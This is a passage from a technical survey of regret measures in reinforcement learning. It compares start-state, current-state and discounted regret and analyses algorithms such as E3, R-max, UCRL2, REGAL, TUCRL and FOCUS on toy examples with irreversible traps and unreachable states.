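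Current-state regret conflicts with start-state regret in one direction, because it leaves out only the consequences of what the agent has already done. The policy it compares the agent with is still judged on the consequences of its own later actions.

A fairer benchmark would be the best that an equally ignorant agent could expect. If the two doors are equally likely to be good, that benchmark is T/2, and either choice meets it. For the known pit, it is 0.6·T, and jumping falls short by nearly that much. This benchmark separates bad luck from recklessness, but somebody has to supply the probabilities. Leike shows that the choice of probabilities matters, because some priors (initial probabilities over environments) stop an agent from ever exploring as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from its present course. Such an agent still acts optimally by its own prior.

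### Environments that forgive mistakes

The other option is to exclude traps. A bound on start-state regret then becomes possible, and theorems about the moving benchmark can provide it. Ryabko and Hutter showed early on that the agent needn't be able to return to earlier states, as long as it can regain its earlier level of reward. They call an environment "recoverable", roughly, if the best long-run average reward is still available after any finite sequence of actions. Recoverability is enough for an agent to come close to the best average infinitely often, but not to stay there, because recovery might take too long. They therefore add a condition, value-stability, under which the loss from k wrong actions grows more slowly than k. They prove that, for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best average reward in all of them.

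Arora and colleagues do much the same for adversaries by assuming that the loss depends only on the current action and the last m actions. Their algorithm repeats each action for a block of rounds, so the effect of earlier actions wears off within the block. With a standard bandit algorithm, this gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3). The assumption excludes both the adversary in their impossibility proof and the pit, because in both cases the first move affects the loss forever.

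Leike's recoverability assumption is the version that links the two kinds of regret directly. It allows any sequence of discount weights, with weight γ_k on the reward at step k. Let Γ_t be the total weight from step t on, and define

v*_t = the best expected value of (γ_t·r_t + γ_{t+1}·r_{t+1} + …)/Γ_t, given the history before step t.

Dividing by Γ_t puts the value on the scale of one step's reward, as multiplying by 1 − γ did before. Now compare an agent that has followed the optimal discounted policy from the beginning with one that has followed some other policy π and switches to the optimal one at step t. The environment is recoverable if

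the largest gap, over all π, between their expected values of v*_t goes to zero as t grows.

The pit fails this test. If π jumps in at step 1, v*_t is 0 at every later step, while for an agent that has kept working it is 0.6. The gap never shrinks, whatever the weights, because every future reward in the pit is 0.

The communicating ring also fails if γ stays fixed. An agent in A needs two steps without reward to reach C. At γ = 0.99 its value is 0.99² × 0.9 = 0.882, against 0.9 for an agent already in C, and this gap of 0.018 stays the same over time. The gap shrinks if the agent becomes more farsighted as time passes. With the weights Leike suggests, γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, it is about 0.9/√t, or 0.009 at step 10,000. In general, any finite weakly communicating environment is recoverable if the agent's effective horizon (the number of steps that carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight)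 grows without limit.

Leike's theorem says that an agent has sublinear regret, measured from the start and without discounting, if three things hold. The environment must be recoverable. The agent must be asymptotically optimal in mean, so that its expected shortfall from the best continuation of its own history goes to zero. And the discount weights must satisfy these conditions:

- Every weight is above zero. Otherwise the agent may do anything at all on the steps that carry no weight.
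- The weights never increase. If they swung up and down, the agent could save its costly actions for the steps with low weight.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than t. If it grew in proportion to t, the agent might keep spending a fixed share of the whole run on exploration.

The weights e^(−√t)/√t meet all of them. With ε = 0.01, the horizon is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and 9,230 steps at step 1,000,000. The second horizon is less than 1% of the steps taken so far.

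The proof compares the agent with whichever rival does best over T steps. Recoverability implies that, late in the run, the rival's position and the agent's position are worth nearly the same to someone who acts optimally from there. Asymptotic optimality implies that the agent does act almost optimally from its own position. Together these mean that from some step t_0 on, the rival's expected advantage in discounted, normalised reward is below ε. A lemma then converts this into a bound on ordinary reward:

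regret over T steps ≤ t_0 + ε·(T − t_0 + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · (the effective horizon at T).

With ε = 0.01, t_0 = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, the weights above give a bound of about 20,400, or 0.02 per step. Since ε can be as small as we like, regret per step goes to zero.

For an agent in the pit, the step of the proof that uses asymptotic optimality still holds, since the agent is acting as well as it can from where it is. The step that uses recoverability fails, because the rival's position at home is worth 0.6 and the agent's is worth 0. Recoverability is therefore what makes the missing term, the difference between start-state and current-state regret, small compared with T.

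The converse of the theorem is false. In Leike's counterexample, an agent repeatedly chooses between an option that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, with a fixed γ. An agent that takes the bad option only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of 10 after 1,000 steps. Yet at each of those steps it falls short of the best continuation by at least 1 − γ, so it is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

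Without recoverability, an agent that discounts can have linear regret even if it knows the environment perfectly and follows its own objective exactly. When γ is below 0.4, the optimal discounted policy takes the rewarded jump at the first step. Its start-state regret is 0.6·T − 1, or 599 over 1,000 steps.

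## Discounted learning: near-optimal from wherever the agent is

When an agent discounts future rewards, it can't match a benchmark fixed at the start, even in an environment without traps. Kearns and Singh (2002) explain why in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. An agent judged by its average reward can recover from "youthful mistakes", the low rewards of its early learning, because a few poor steps hardly affect a long average. Under discounting, the early steps carry most of the weight. Suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy is worth more than 100. If an agent earns nothing for 461 steps while it explores, and then earns the maximum reward of 1 on every step forever, its discounted value from the first step is 100 × 0.99^461, or about 0.97.

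Kearns and Singh therefore settle for a weaker goal. After a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε, the agent should have a policy whose value from its current state is within ε of V* for that state. In effect, they treat the current state as the start and discount from there.

Kearns and Singh's algorithm, E3 (for "Explicit Explore or Exploit"), achieves this goal with high probability in any finite MDP. In a state it has rarely visited, it takes the action it has tried least often there. After enough visits, the state counts as "known". From a known state, it computes two plans, one for collecting reward within the known states and one for reaching an unknown state quickly. Kearns and Singh prove that either the reward plan is near-optimal or the exploration plan has a reasonable chance of success. If the reward plan is near-optimal, the algorithm halts and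 outputs it; otherwise, it follows the exploration plan.

In the home-and-pit example, E3 jumps by step 2. If it works at step 1, it jumps next, because one visit isn't enough to make the home known and the jump is the action it has tried less often. In the pit, it tries each action until the pit is known, finds that the best plan is worth 0, and halts with a policy that is exactly optimal for its current state, so the theorem holds in full. This version of E3 receives V* as an input. The version that doesn't need V* explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it tries to collect any reward.

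Kearns and Singh remark that their discounted results extend without modification to all multichain MDPs, where the long-run average reward can depend on the starting state. This makes sense because their discounted goal never refers to the state where the agent began. The undiscounted results need a change, and they offer two options. One is to adopt the discounted goal, a policy that is near-optimal from the state the agent has reached. The other is to judge each rival policy by its average reward from its worst starting state. In the home and pit example, that benchmark is 0, as is Ryabko and Hutter's worst-case value.

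Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, motivate the choice of criterion with a version of the two doors. They mention that Fiechter had earlier avoided "unfairly penalizing" a wrong first guess by letting the agent restart from a fixed state. They also explain that averaging the agent's discounted values over all the states it visits would remove the effect of discounting, leaving only the average reward. The reward at step u has weight 1 in the value from step u, γ in the value from step u − 1, γ² in the value from step u − 2, and so on, and for all but the earliest rewards these weights add up to nearly 1/(1 − γ). Strehl and Littman therefore average the agent's losses relative to V*(s_t).

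### Counting the steps that fall short

The guarantee for E3 concerns one policy in one state. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to the whole run. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps t at which

the agent's own value at step t < V*(s_t) − ε.

The agent's own value is its expected discounted reward from step t on, given its history and accounting for any exploration it still has to do. Kakade notes the "somewhat self-referential nature" of this condition, since the agent's choices determine the states in which it is judged.

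Kakade proves a bound on this count for a version of R-max, an algorithm that plans as if every unknown state gave the maximum reward forever. The bound is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ), and it doesn't depend on the length of the run. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) gives it as order S²K/(ε³(1 − γ)^6) for S states and K actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) tightens the analysis, with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

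R-max assigns the pit the highest possible value until the agent has been there. Kakade's version also takes the least-tried action in any unknown state, so its agent too jumps into the pit by step 2. Kakade says that the theorem covers only the states the agent "happens to visit" and doesn't promise a near-optimal policy from every state. He says the count addresses a rather different question from how to maximise total reward over the run, though he thinks it unreasonable to expect an agent with no prior knowledge to maximise that total.

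Strehl and colleagues point out that the count puts no limit on when the agent acts poorly or how poorly it acts. It can't limit the timing, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the MDP and any learner will make mistakes when it first arrives. For traps, the lack of a limit on severity matters more. With ε = 1, a step on which the agent gives up 1.1 units of discounted value counts as much as one on which it gives up 60.

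Suppose the agent makes the plain jump at step 11, with γ = 0.99. At k steps before the jump, the agent's own value is 60 × 0.99^k below V*(H) = 60, because the jump still lies ahead. This shortfall is above 1 at each of the first 11 steps, so they all count. No later step counts, because V* and the agent's own value are both 0 in the pit. If the agent jumps much later, only 408 steps count: the jump and the 407 steps before it.

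Suppose the home offers the two jobs with pay rates of 0.6 and 0.5. An agent that always does the worse job has a value of 50 instead of 60, so every step adds to its count, which grows forever, while an agent that jumps at step 1 has a count of 1.

### Average loss

Kakade's count uses expected values. Strehl and Littman wanted a measure based on the rewards an agent actually receives. In a run of T steps, they define the loss at step t as

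V*(s_t) − (r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … up to the reward at step T),

and average it over the run. The average loss in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* is an undiscounted relative of this measure.

They prove that a small count implies a small average loss. Suppose that at most C steps fall short by more than ε. Each of those steps loses at most 1/(1 − γ), each of the others loses at most ε, and the luck in the actual rewards averages out over a long run. The average loss is then at most about

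2ε + C/((1 − γ)·T).

Since C doesn't depend on T, the second term goes to zero as the run gets longer. But one of those C steps may be the step into the pit. That step counts for at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, while the reward lost by taking it grows with T.

Average loss can even be lower for the jumper than for an agent that does everything right. Over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, an agent that takes the plain jump at step 11 has an average loss of 0.63, while an agent that always works has one of 5.94. The definition stops counting rewards when the run ends, but V*(H) includes rewards from work that would have come afterwards, so the worker seems to fall short during the last few hundred steps. The agent in the pit has no later rewards to leave out. Strehl and Littman want the run to be much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, and both averages go to zero as it lengthens, but the worker's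 remains more than nine times as large.

### A zero-regret agent with γ = 0

Auer and Ortner warned about a gap between average loss and total regret, and Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) give an extreme example of it in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. They set γ = 0, so only the immediate reward matters and V*(s) is the largest reward available in one step from s. Any agent that always takes the largest immediate reward then has zero loss, even if it never reaches the states with high rewards.

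The difference can be large even without traps. In the ring A → B → C → A, staying gives a reward of 0.2 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.9 in C, and moving gives 0. With γ = 0, an agent that stays in A has zero loss at every step and collects 200 over 1,000 steps. An agent that walks from A to C and stays there loses 0.2 on leaving A and 0.5 on leaving B, for a total loss of 0.7, but collects 898.2.

The result is even worse when the jump is rewarded. With γ = 0, V*(H) is 1, the reward for jumping. The agent that jumps at step 1 has no loss then or later, and its total reward is 1. The agent that works for 1,000 steps gets a total reward of 600, but its loss is 0.4 per step, or 400 in total.

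A larger γ fixes the problem in the ring. Once γ is above 5/9, the best discounted policy from A is to walk to C. At γ = 0.99, V*(A) is 88.2 and staying in A is worth only 20, so an agent that stays there loses 68.2 at every step. But in the pit, the loss per step is zero at every γ. The example with γ = 0 therefore has two faults. It ignores future rewards, which hides the agent's loss in the ring. It also measures loss only from the states the agent reaches, so the damage from entering the pit is never counted.

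Jaksch and colleagues also object that a sum of losses over the visited states is "less natural" than undiscounted regret. Discounting makes later rewards matter less, but the sum gives every step the same weight. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the loss from a plain jump at step 901, discounted to step 1, is 60 × 0.99^900, or about 0.007. The same jump adds about 6,000 to the sum of losses.

### γ-regret

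Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proposed a discounted measure with the usual form of a regret:

γ-regret = the sum, over t from 1 to T, of (1 − γ)·V*(s_t) − r_t.

For a fixed T, γ-regret approaches current-state regret as γ approaches 1.

They were motivated by limited time rather than traps. They describe an MDP with a poor region and a rich region, joined by a chain of states that each give a reward of −1. Suppose the chain has 100 states, the poor region gives 1 per step and the rich region gives 3. Crossing gives more total reward only if the run lasts more than about 200 steps, but regret based on the gain uses a benchmark of 3 per step even in a run of 50 steps. With γ-regret, researchers can match γ to the time available. In this example, the best discounted policy crosses only if γ is above about 0.993, an average horizon of about 145 steps.

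γ-regret also permits bounds for every finite MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, whether or not it has traps. Liu and Su prove that an optimistic form of Q-learning (a method that learns the value of each action in each state directly) has γ-regret of order √(SKT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 at most, ignoring logarithmic factors. They report that He and colleagues later improved both this bound and the lower bound, so that they now meet at √(SKT/(1 − γ)). For the home and the pit with two actions, γ = 0.99 and a million steps, this expression is 20,000, or 0.02 per step.

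Other researchers use the word "regret" for slightly different sums. *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) adds up V*(s_t) minus the agent's own value at step t. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) multiplies that sum by 1 − γ. For the plain jump with γ = 0.99 and a run of 1,000 steps, the definitions give these results:

| Measure | Jump at step 1 | Jump at step 11 | Jump at step 901 | Never jump |
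|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-regret | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum of V*(s_t) minus own value | 60 | 628 | 5,999 | 0 |
| The same sum times 1 − γ | 0.6 | 6.28 | 60 | 0 |
| Kakade's count, ε = 1 | 1 | 11 | 408 | 0 |
| Start-state regret, undiscounted | 600 | 594 | 60 | 0 |

γ-regret counts only the step at which the agent jumps, because each step of work earns exactly (1 − γ)V*(H) = 0.6. The sum of value differences also counts the steps before the jump, when the agent's own value already reflects what it is going to do, so for the jump at step 11 it comes to the same 628 as deviation regret. It can never exceed 60/(1 − γ) = 6,000, however long the run and whenever the agent jumps.

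Liu and Su prove that the sum times 1 − γ differs from γ-regret by at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. The reward at step u appears in the agent's values from steps 1 to u, with weights that add up to (1 − γ^u)/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ gives it a total weight of 1 − γ^u, compared with 1 in γ-regret, so the agent's early rewards count for less. For the jump at step 11 in the table, the difference is 0.6 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^10) = 5.68.

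Because this gap is bounded, the choice of definition doesn't affect whether regret per step goes to zero. All the discounted measures stop growing once the agent is in the pit. None of them is higher for the jump at step 1 than for the jump at step 901, whereas start-state regret is ten times higher for the earlier jump.

### When γ-regret controls average reward

In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) concede that γ-regret "may appear to be a weaker regret notion" because the comparison follows the agent's own trajectory instead of an optimal policy's. They value it because it allows sublinear bounds without assumptions about which states the agent can reach.

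Their algorithm, FOCUS, records where each action has led, adds a bonus to the value of actions it is uncertain about, and takes the action that then looks best. Each time the number of tries of some action in some state reaches a power of two, it solves its estimated MDP again. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its γ-regret is with high probability at most

√(S·K·Var) + Γ·H·S·K.

Var is the sum, over the run, of the variance of V* at the next state, so it measures how much chance affects the agent's prospects. Γ is the largest number of states that any action can lead to. H is an input to the algorithm and must be at least the span of V* (its highest value over the states minus its lowest). In the worst case, with H equal to the span, the leading term matches the best possible rate. If moves involve no chance, Var is 0 and Γ is 1, so the bound hardly grows with T. In the home and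 the pit example at γ = 0.99, the span is 60 and the bound is about 60 × 2 × 2 = 240.

Zamir and colleagues then use γ-regret to bound ordinary regret. If the MDP is weakly communicating,

T·g* − (r_1 + … + r_T) ≤ (1 − γ) · (span of V*) · T + γ-regret.

To see why, we can add and subtract (1 − γ)V*(s_t) at each step, which splits the regret against g* into the γ-regret and the sum of g* − (1 − γ)V*(s_t). If an agent follows a policy that achieves the gain g*, the long-run average of (1 − γ) times the policy's discounted value, over the states it visits, is g*. Since V* is at least the policy's value in every state, (1 − γ)V* is at least g* in some state, and in every other state it is at least g* minus (1 − γ) times the span.

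How useful the inequality is depends on the term with the span. Here is that term for T = 1,000, in the ring and in the home and the pit with the plain jump:

| γ | Span of V*, ring | Term, ring | Span of V*, home and pit | Term, home and pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 700 | 0.6 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 171 | 6 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 1.791 | 17.9 | 60 | 600 |
| 0.999 | 1.799 | 1.8 | 600 | 600 |

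At γ = 0 the ring's term is 700, which equals the regret of the agent that stays in A with zero loss. As γ rises, the factor 1 − γ shrinks the term towards zero, because the span levels off at 1.8, the reward an agent loses by starting in A instead of C. The term shrinks to zero in every weakly communicating MDP, because the span of V* is at most twice the span of the optimal bias. Zamir and colleagues set γ = 1 − 1/T, which keeps the term to at most twice the bias span for any T. A small γ-regret then guarantees a small regret against g*.

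The method achieves the best possible worst-case rate for average reward, of order √(bias span × SKT), and does so after far shorter runs than before. If the algorithm doesn't know the bias span in advance, the rate holds once T exceeds (bias span)²·S³·K. The only earlier algorithm that was both computationally practical and optimal needed T to exceed (bias span)^10·S^40·K^20. For the ring, with three states, two actions and a bias span of 1.8, these expressions come to about 175 and more than 10^27 steps. Zamir and colleagues also prove that, without advance knowledge of the span, no algorithm can lower the exponent on the bias span below 2.

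In the home and the pit, the span of V* is 0.6/(1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ cancels, so the term stays at 0.6·T for every γ. The inequality still holds with g*(H) as the benchmark. For the jump at step 11, it gives 594 ≤ 600.6, where γ-regret contributes 0.6 of the 600.6. But an agent that never earned anything would also satisfy a bound of 0.6·T, so a small γ-regret no longer implies anything about average reward.

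With γ = 1 − 1/T, the bound on γ-regret is useless in this MDP as well, because H has to be at least 0.6·T. The term Γ·H·S·K is then at least 2.4·T, more than an agent can lose in T steps. Sublinear γ-regret without structural assumptions is therefore possible only if γ stays well below 1 − 1/T. But at a fixed γ of 0.99, the theorem covers the home and the pit for any T, and an agent that jumps at step 1 satisfies its bound with a γ-regret of 0.6.

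## Average-reward regret when some states cannot be reached again

Most theorems about undiscounted regret compare the agent with T·g*, a benchmark that stays the same whatever state the agent reaches. They can do this because they assume the agent can recover from its mistakes, and their bounds depend on how long recovery takes.

### The diameter and UCRL2

Jaksch and colleagues measure the time needed to undo a mistake by the diameter of the MDP. For any two states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average. The diameter is the longest of these travel times:

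D = the maximum over pairs s, s′ of the minimum over policies of E(number of steps from s to s′).

The ring A → B → C → A has a diameter of 2, because the longest trips, such as the one from A to C, take two steps. An MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

Suppose the pit had a ladder, and each attempt to climb it brought the agent home with probability 0.01. Getting out would take 100 steps on average, so D would be 100. With a plain jump, the agent would then lose 0.6 on the jump and 0.6 on each of the 100 steps in the pit, or 60.6 in all. Jaksch and colleagues say that regret bounds seem to need a finite diameter because a learner has to try actions that may turn out badly, and each trial can take it into a "bad part" of the MDP, where getting back takes up to D steps.

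Their algorithm is UCRL2 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound for reinforcement learning"). With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret from any starting state is at most

34·D·S·√(K·T·ln(T/δ))

for S states and K actions. In the ring, with two actions and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 13 million after 100 million steps, or 0.13 per step. After one million steps it is still larger than T and so says nothing. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound on expected regret that grows only like D²S²K·ln(T)/g, where g is the difference in gain between the best policy and the next best. In the other direction, they show that for large enough S, K, D and T, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015·√(D·S·K·T) in some MDP with diameter D. Slow recovery therefore makes learning more expensive for any algorithm.

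Current-state regret also behaves oddly when the ladder almost never works. Suppose each attempt to climb succeeds with probability one in a million. The gain of the pit is then 0.6, because an agent that keeps climbing eventually gets home and can work there forever. An agent that jumps at step 11 of 1,000 has a regret of about 594 by either formula. Without the ladder, start-state regret is still 594, but current-state regret drops to 0.6. Yet if the agent spent the remaining 989 steps trying to climb, its experience would be the same with or without the ladder in 999 runs out of 1,000.

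### How optimism leads into the pit

At the start of each episode, UCRL2 estimates the reward and the transition probabilities of every action from what it has observed. It puts a margin of error around each estimate, which gives a set of plausible MDPs. It then picks the MDP in this set with the highest gain and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. The agent follows this policy until it has tried some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together, and then starts a new episode.

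In a communicating MDP, this optimism is useful. If the chosen plan is as good as it looked, the agent does well. If it isn't, the agent collects evidence against it, which shrinks the margins, and can return from wherever the plan took it.

At home, before the agent has tried anything, both work and the jump could plausibly give a reward of 1. Each step of work gives 0.6 and narrows the margin of error around that figure. UCRL, Auer and Ortner's predecessor to UCRL2, allows an error of √(ln(2·t^α·S·K)/(2N)) at step t for a reward estimated from N tries, with α above 2. With α = 3, the margin falls below 0.4 after 42 steps of work, so the highest plausible reward for work is then below 1. The agent has never tried the jump, so a reward of 1 for it is still plausible. In one plausible MDP, the jump gives a reward of 1 and leads back home. In another, it leads to a place that gives a reward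 of 1 forever. The next time the algorithm plans, it chooses the jump, if it hasn't done so already.

The agent then gets the evidence against jumping, as intended, but too late to use it. It also stays optimistic in the pit. Every action it tries there gives a reward of 0 and leads back to P, but a finite number of tries can't rule out a small chance of getting home. Auer and Ortner point out that the algorithm can't distinguish a very unlikely transition from an impossible one, so there is "no way to falsify the wrong belief".

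In the pit, looking for an exit costs nothing. In other places it can cost the agent a fixed share of its reward forever. Suppose the home has no pit, and the agent can either work for 0.6 or idle for 0. Both actions keep it at home. The designer's list of states also includes a palace that no action leads to. Since the agent has never seen the palace, the algorithm plans as if it paid 1 per step. Let q be the largest plausible probability that an action leads there. Waiting for the palace takes 1/q steps, and each step forgoes 1 minus the action's reward, so the optimistic plan compares

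0.4/q for work with 1/q for idling, each with its own q.

UCRL2's margins shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N. As the agent works, q for work falls until idling seems to lose less reward on the way to the palace. The two losses are equal when the agent has worked 6.25 times as often as it has idled. It therefore keeps idling on about one step in seven, which loses about 0.083 reward per step on average, or 83,000 over a million steps.

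### REGAL

Bartlett and Tewari set out to remove the requirement that every state be reachable. They keep to weakly communicating MDPs because an agent might otherwise start where it can't reach the best states. Using the gain of the starting state as the benchmark solves that problem, but it doesn't help when the agent can reach good states at the start and loses access to them while learning, as in the two-door example. Using current-state regret instead makes guarantees possible in that case too.

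Within the weakly communicating class, Bartlett and Tewari replace the diameter with the span of the optimal bias. When an agent passes once through a poor state on its way to a good region, nobody should care how long the way back would take. In their example, state 1 pays 1 − α per step, one action there leads to state 2 with probability ε, and state 2 pays 1 forever. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the diameter is infinite because there is no way back. The trip to state 2 takes 100 steps, but each step on the way loses only 0.1, so the span is 10. (Strictly speaking, this MDP isn't weakly communicating, since the agent can choose to stay in state 1 forever, but its gain is 1 everywhere.)

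Their algorithm, REGAL, chooses among the plausible MDPs by

gain − C·(span of the optimal bias)

instead of by gain alone. With the right values of C, its regret is at most of order span·S·√(K·T), ignoring logarithmic factors. But those values depend on how often the agent will take each action during the coming episode, which nobody knows beforehand. A version called REGAL.C avoids the problem if the user supplies an upper limit H on the span, and considers only plausible MDPs within that limit.

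The limit on the span stops the agent from searching for the imaginary palace. If idling leads to the palace with probability q and the span is at most H, the gain of the idling plan is at most H·q. With H = 10, idling looks worse than working once q falls below 0.06, and the agent stops idling. The limit does not prevent the jump, because an MDP in which the jump gives a reward of 1 and leads home has a span of 0.

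A third version, REGAL.D, was meant to achieve a regret bound without knowing the span in advance, but Fruit and colleagues found a major flaw in its proof and wondered whether this meant such a bound was impossible. The algorithm of Zamir and colleagues has since achieved one for long enough runs.

### The worst closed region as a benchmark

Auer and Ortner considered what to ask of an agent in a multichain MDP, where it may end up in a poor part that no policy can leave. They write that "it seems fair" to compete with

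the maximum over policies π of the minimum over the closed regions of π of the gain of π in that region.

A closed region of a policy is a set of states in which an agent following that policy keeps circulating once it has entered. Auer and Ortner credit the idea to Kearns and Singh, whose version judges each policy by its worst starting state and considers only policies whose average reward settles within a given time. The two versions agree because an agent that starts outside every closed region ends up in one of them, so its expected return is an average of the regions' returns. With this benchmark, Kearns and Singh's undiscounted theorems extend to every finite MDP.

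The benchmark is 0 in the home and the pit because P is a closed region under every policy. An agent that takes the plain jump at step 1 has a regret of 0, and one that works for 1,000 steps has a regret of −600. Both meet the target, so only the size of the surplus distinguishes them.

The target also depends on states the agent can never reach. In the communicating ring it is 0.9. If the designer adds a state that gives reward 0, leads only to itself and can't be entered from the ring, the target drops to 0, although the agent can still do everything it could before. Ryabko and Hutter's worst-case value doesn't have this fault, because it is taken only over histories that can happen.

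Auer and Ortner also suggest that UCRL could handle multichain MDPs if it were given the closed regions of each policy, by restricting its plausible MDPs to those with the same structure. But an agent has to infer this structure from experience, and the exploration required depends on the smallest nonzero transition probability. They write that logarithmic regret seems impossible when that probability is unknown. Twelve years later, Fruit and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind.

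### TUCRL and states that can never be reached

Fruit and colleagues considered cases like the imaginary palace, which arise when designers build the state space by combining every value of one variable with every value of another. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car rocks its way out of a valley, the state is a position and a velocity. The state space therefore includes a car moving right at the left edge of the track, which can't happen because the car would need a run-up from beyond the edge.

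The formalisation splits the states into two sets. The reachable set contains the starting state s_1 and every state that some policy can reach from it. All other states form the remainder, which the agent never visits. The benchmark for regret is g*(s_1).

In their abstract, they claim efficient learning "in any finite Markov Decision Process", but the result depends on the earlier condition that the agent can return to s_1 from every state it can reach. Under this condition, called Assumption 1, the reachable set is communicating, and the whole MDP is "non-communicating" only because of states the agent can't reach. An agent that starts at home fails the condition because it can reach P from H but can't return. An agent that starts in the pit meets it because P is the only state it can reach, and its benchmark is 0. Whenever the assumption holds, the gain is the same in every state the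 agent can visit, so start-state and current-state regret are equal.

An agent can't simply ignore the states it hasn't seen. In the ring, an agent that starts in A and plans only with A would stay there for 0.2 per step and lose 0.7 on every step. The algorithm of Fruit and colleagues, TUCRL ("truncated upper-confidence for reinforcement learning"), therefore ignores unseen states selectively. Suppose the agent has tried an action N times and has never reached an unseen state by it. At step t, TUCRL sets the probability of reaching such a state to zero if

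N − 1 > √(t/(S·K)).

As long as N is smaller than the right-hand side, the plan may use the largest probability that the data allow. The right-hand side keeps growing, so an action that once looked closed can become open again. This helps keep the agent from giving up too early on a rare transition.

With the home and the imaginary palace, S·K is 4. The threshold is 50 at step 10,000 and 500 at step 1,000,000. Fruit and colleagues prove that in T steps the agent takes actions below the threshold at most

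2·(√(S_C·K·T) + S_C·K)

times, where S_C is the number of reachable states. Here S_C is 1, so the limit for a million steps is 2,832. If the agent idled on every one of them, it would lose about 1,700 units of reward, compared with 83,000 for the agent that never stops looking.

In the example with the home and the pit, TUCRL jumps, as UCRL2 does. It hasn't tried the jump, so the jump's highest plausible reward is still 1.

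Under Assumption 1, with rewards between 0 and 1, TUCRL's regret is with high probability at most of order

D_C·√(Γ_C·S_C·K·T) + D_C²·S³·K,

ignoring logarithmic factors. D_C is the diameter of the reachable set and Γ_C is the largest number of states that an action can lead to within it. The part that grows with √T doesn't depend on the unreachable states at all. They do affect the other part, which covers an early phase in which the agent may lose a fixed amount at every step, and which contains the cube of the total number of states.

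Fruit and colleagues tested the algorithm on the taxi problem, in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. Each state consists of the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, and 100 of the 500 states are unreachable. Averaged over 20 runs, UCRL's regret grew in proportion to time, while TUCRL learned the task. After they removed the 100 unreachable states, the two algorithms performed similarly. SCAL, a practical version of REGAL.C that is given a limit on the bias span, did better than TUCRL. For these runs the researchers multiplied the margins on transition probabilities and rewards by 0.01. The theorem doesn't cover versions with margins this small, but UCRL and TUCRL differed in the way the theory predicts.

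In a second test with three states, one of them unreachable, TUCRL's regret rose in sudden steps separated by longer and longer pauses. Each step came from an episode in which some action had fallen below the threshold, so the agent searched for the unreachable state again. Over time these steps add up to growth like √T, whereas SCAL's regret appeared to grow like ln T.

### An unlikely door and a missing one

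Fruit and colleagues prove that the slower learning isn't specific to TUCRL. They consider a family of MDPs with two states, x and y. The agent starts in x, where it has two actions, here called "rest" and "knock". Resting pays 1/2. Knocking pays 0 and leads to y with probability ε, and in y the agent can earn 1 per step. The agent knows everything about the MDP except ε. If ε is above zero, however small, the best policy is to knock until the agent reaches y, for a gain of 1. If ε is zero, y can't be reached and the best policy is to rest, for a gain of 1/2.

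According to their theorem, no algorithm can have both of these properties, even if it knows T in advance:

- For every ε above zero, its expected regret is below T/6 once T exceeds some polynomial in 1/ε.
- For ε = 0, its expected regret eventually stays below a constant times a fixed power of ln T.

For example, suppose T = 1,000,000 and the algorithm keeps its regret at 10·ln T, or about 138, when there is no door. Each knock adds 1/2 to its regret, so it knocks at most 276 times on average. Now suppose there is a door, and each knock opens it with probability ε = 1/552. Until the door opens, the agent sees exactly what it would see without one, so it knocks no more often. The chance that the door ever opens is therefore at most 276/552, or one half. In the other half of the runs, the agent earns at most 500,000 instead of about 1,000,000, so its expected regret is about T/4 or more. An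 agent willing to knock 5,000 times would almost certainly have got in, and would have added only 2,500 to its regret if there had been no door.

As T increases, the permitted number of knocks grows only like a power of ln T, so the value of 1/ε at which the agent fails grows equally slowly. T is then far larger than any polynomial in that value, which contradicts the requirement to learn quickly. For some small ε, an algorithm that guarantees logarithmic regret when the door is missing must lose a fixed share of its reward for a number of steps that is exponential in a power of the diameter 1/ε. Fruit and colleagues conclude that an efficient algorithm should give up logarithmic regret.

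Nothing irreversible happens in this example. Each knock loses the agent half a unit and leaves it where it was, so a patient agent can keep testing for a door that may not exist and still hold its regret to the order of √T. At the two doors, a single wrong choice loses the agent everything. It can test an action that may be a trap only once, so regret proportional to T is unavoidable.

### Benchmarks in work from 2025 and 2026

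Recent work on average-reward regret mostly keeps the fixed benchmark and assumes traps away.

| Work | MDPs in its main results | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Boone and Maillard | Communicating | T·g* |
| Boone | Communicating | T·g*(s_1) |
| Zamir and colleagues, undiscounted part | Weakly communicating | T·g* |
| Wang and Si | Weakly communicating | T·g*(s_1) |
| Yu and Heidt | All finite MDPs | g*(s) in every state, without regret |
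| Plaut and colleagues | Multichain | A mentor's reward |

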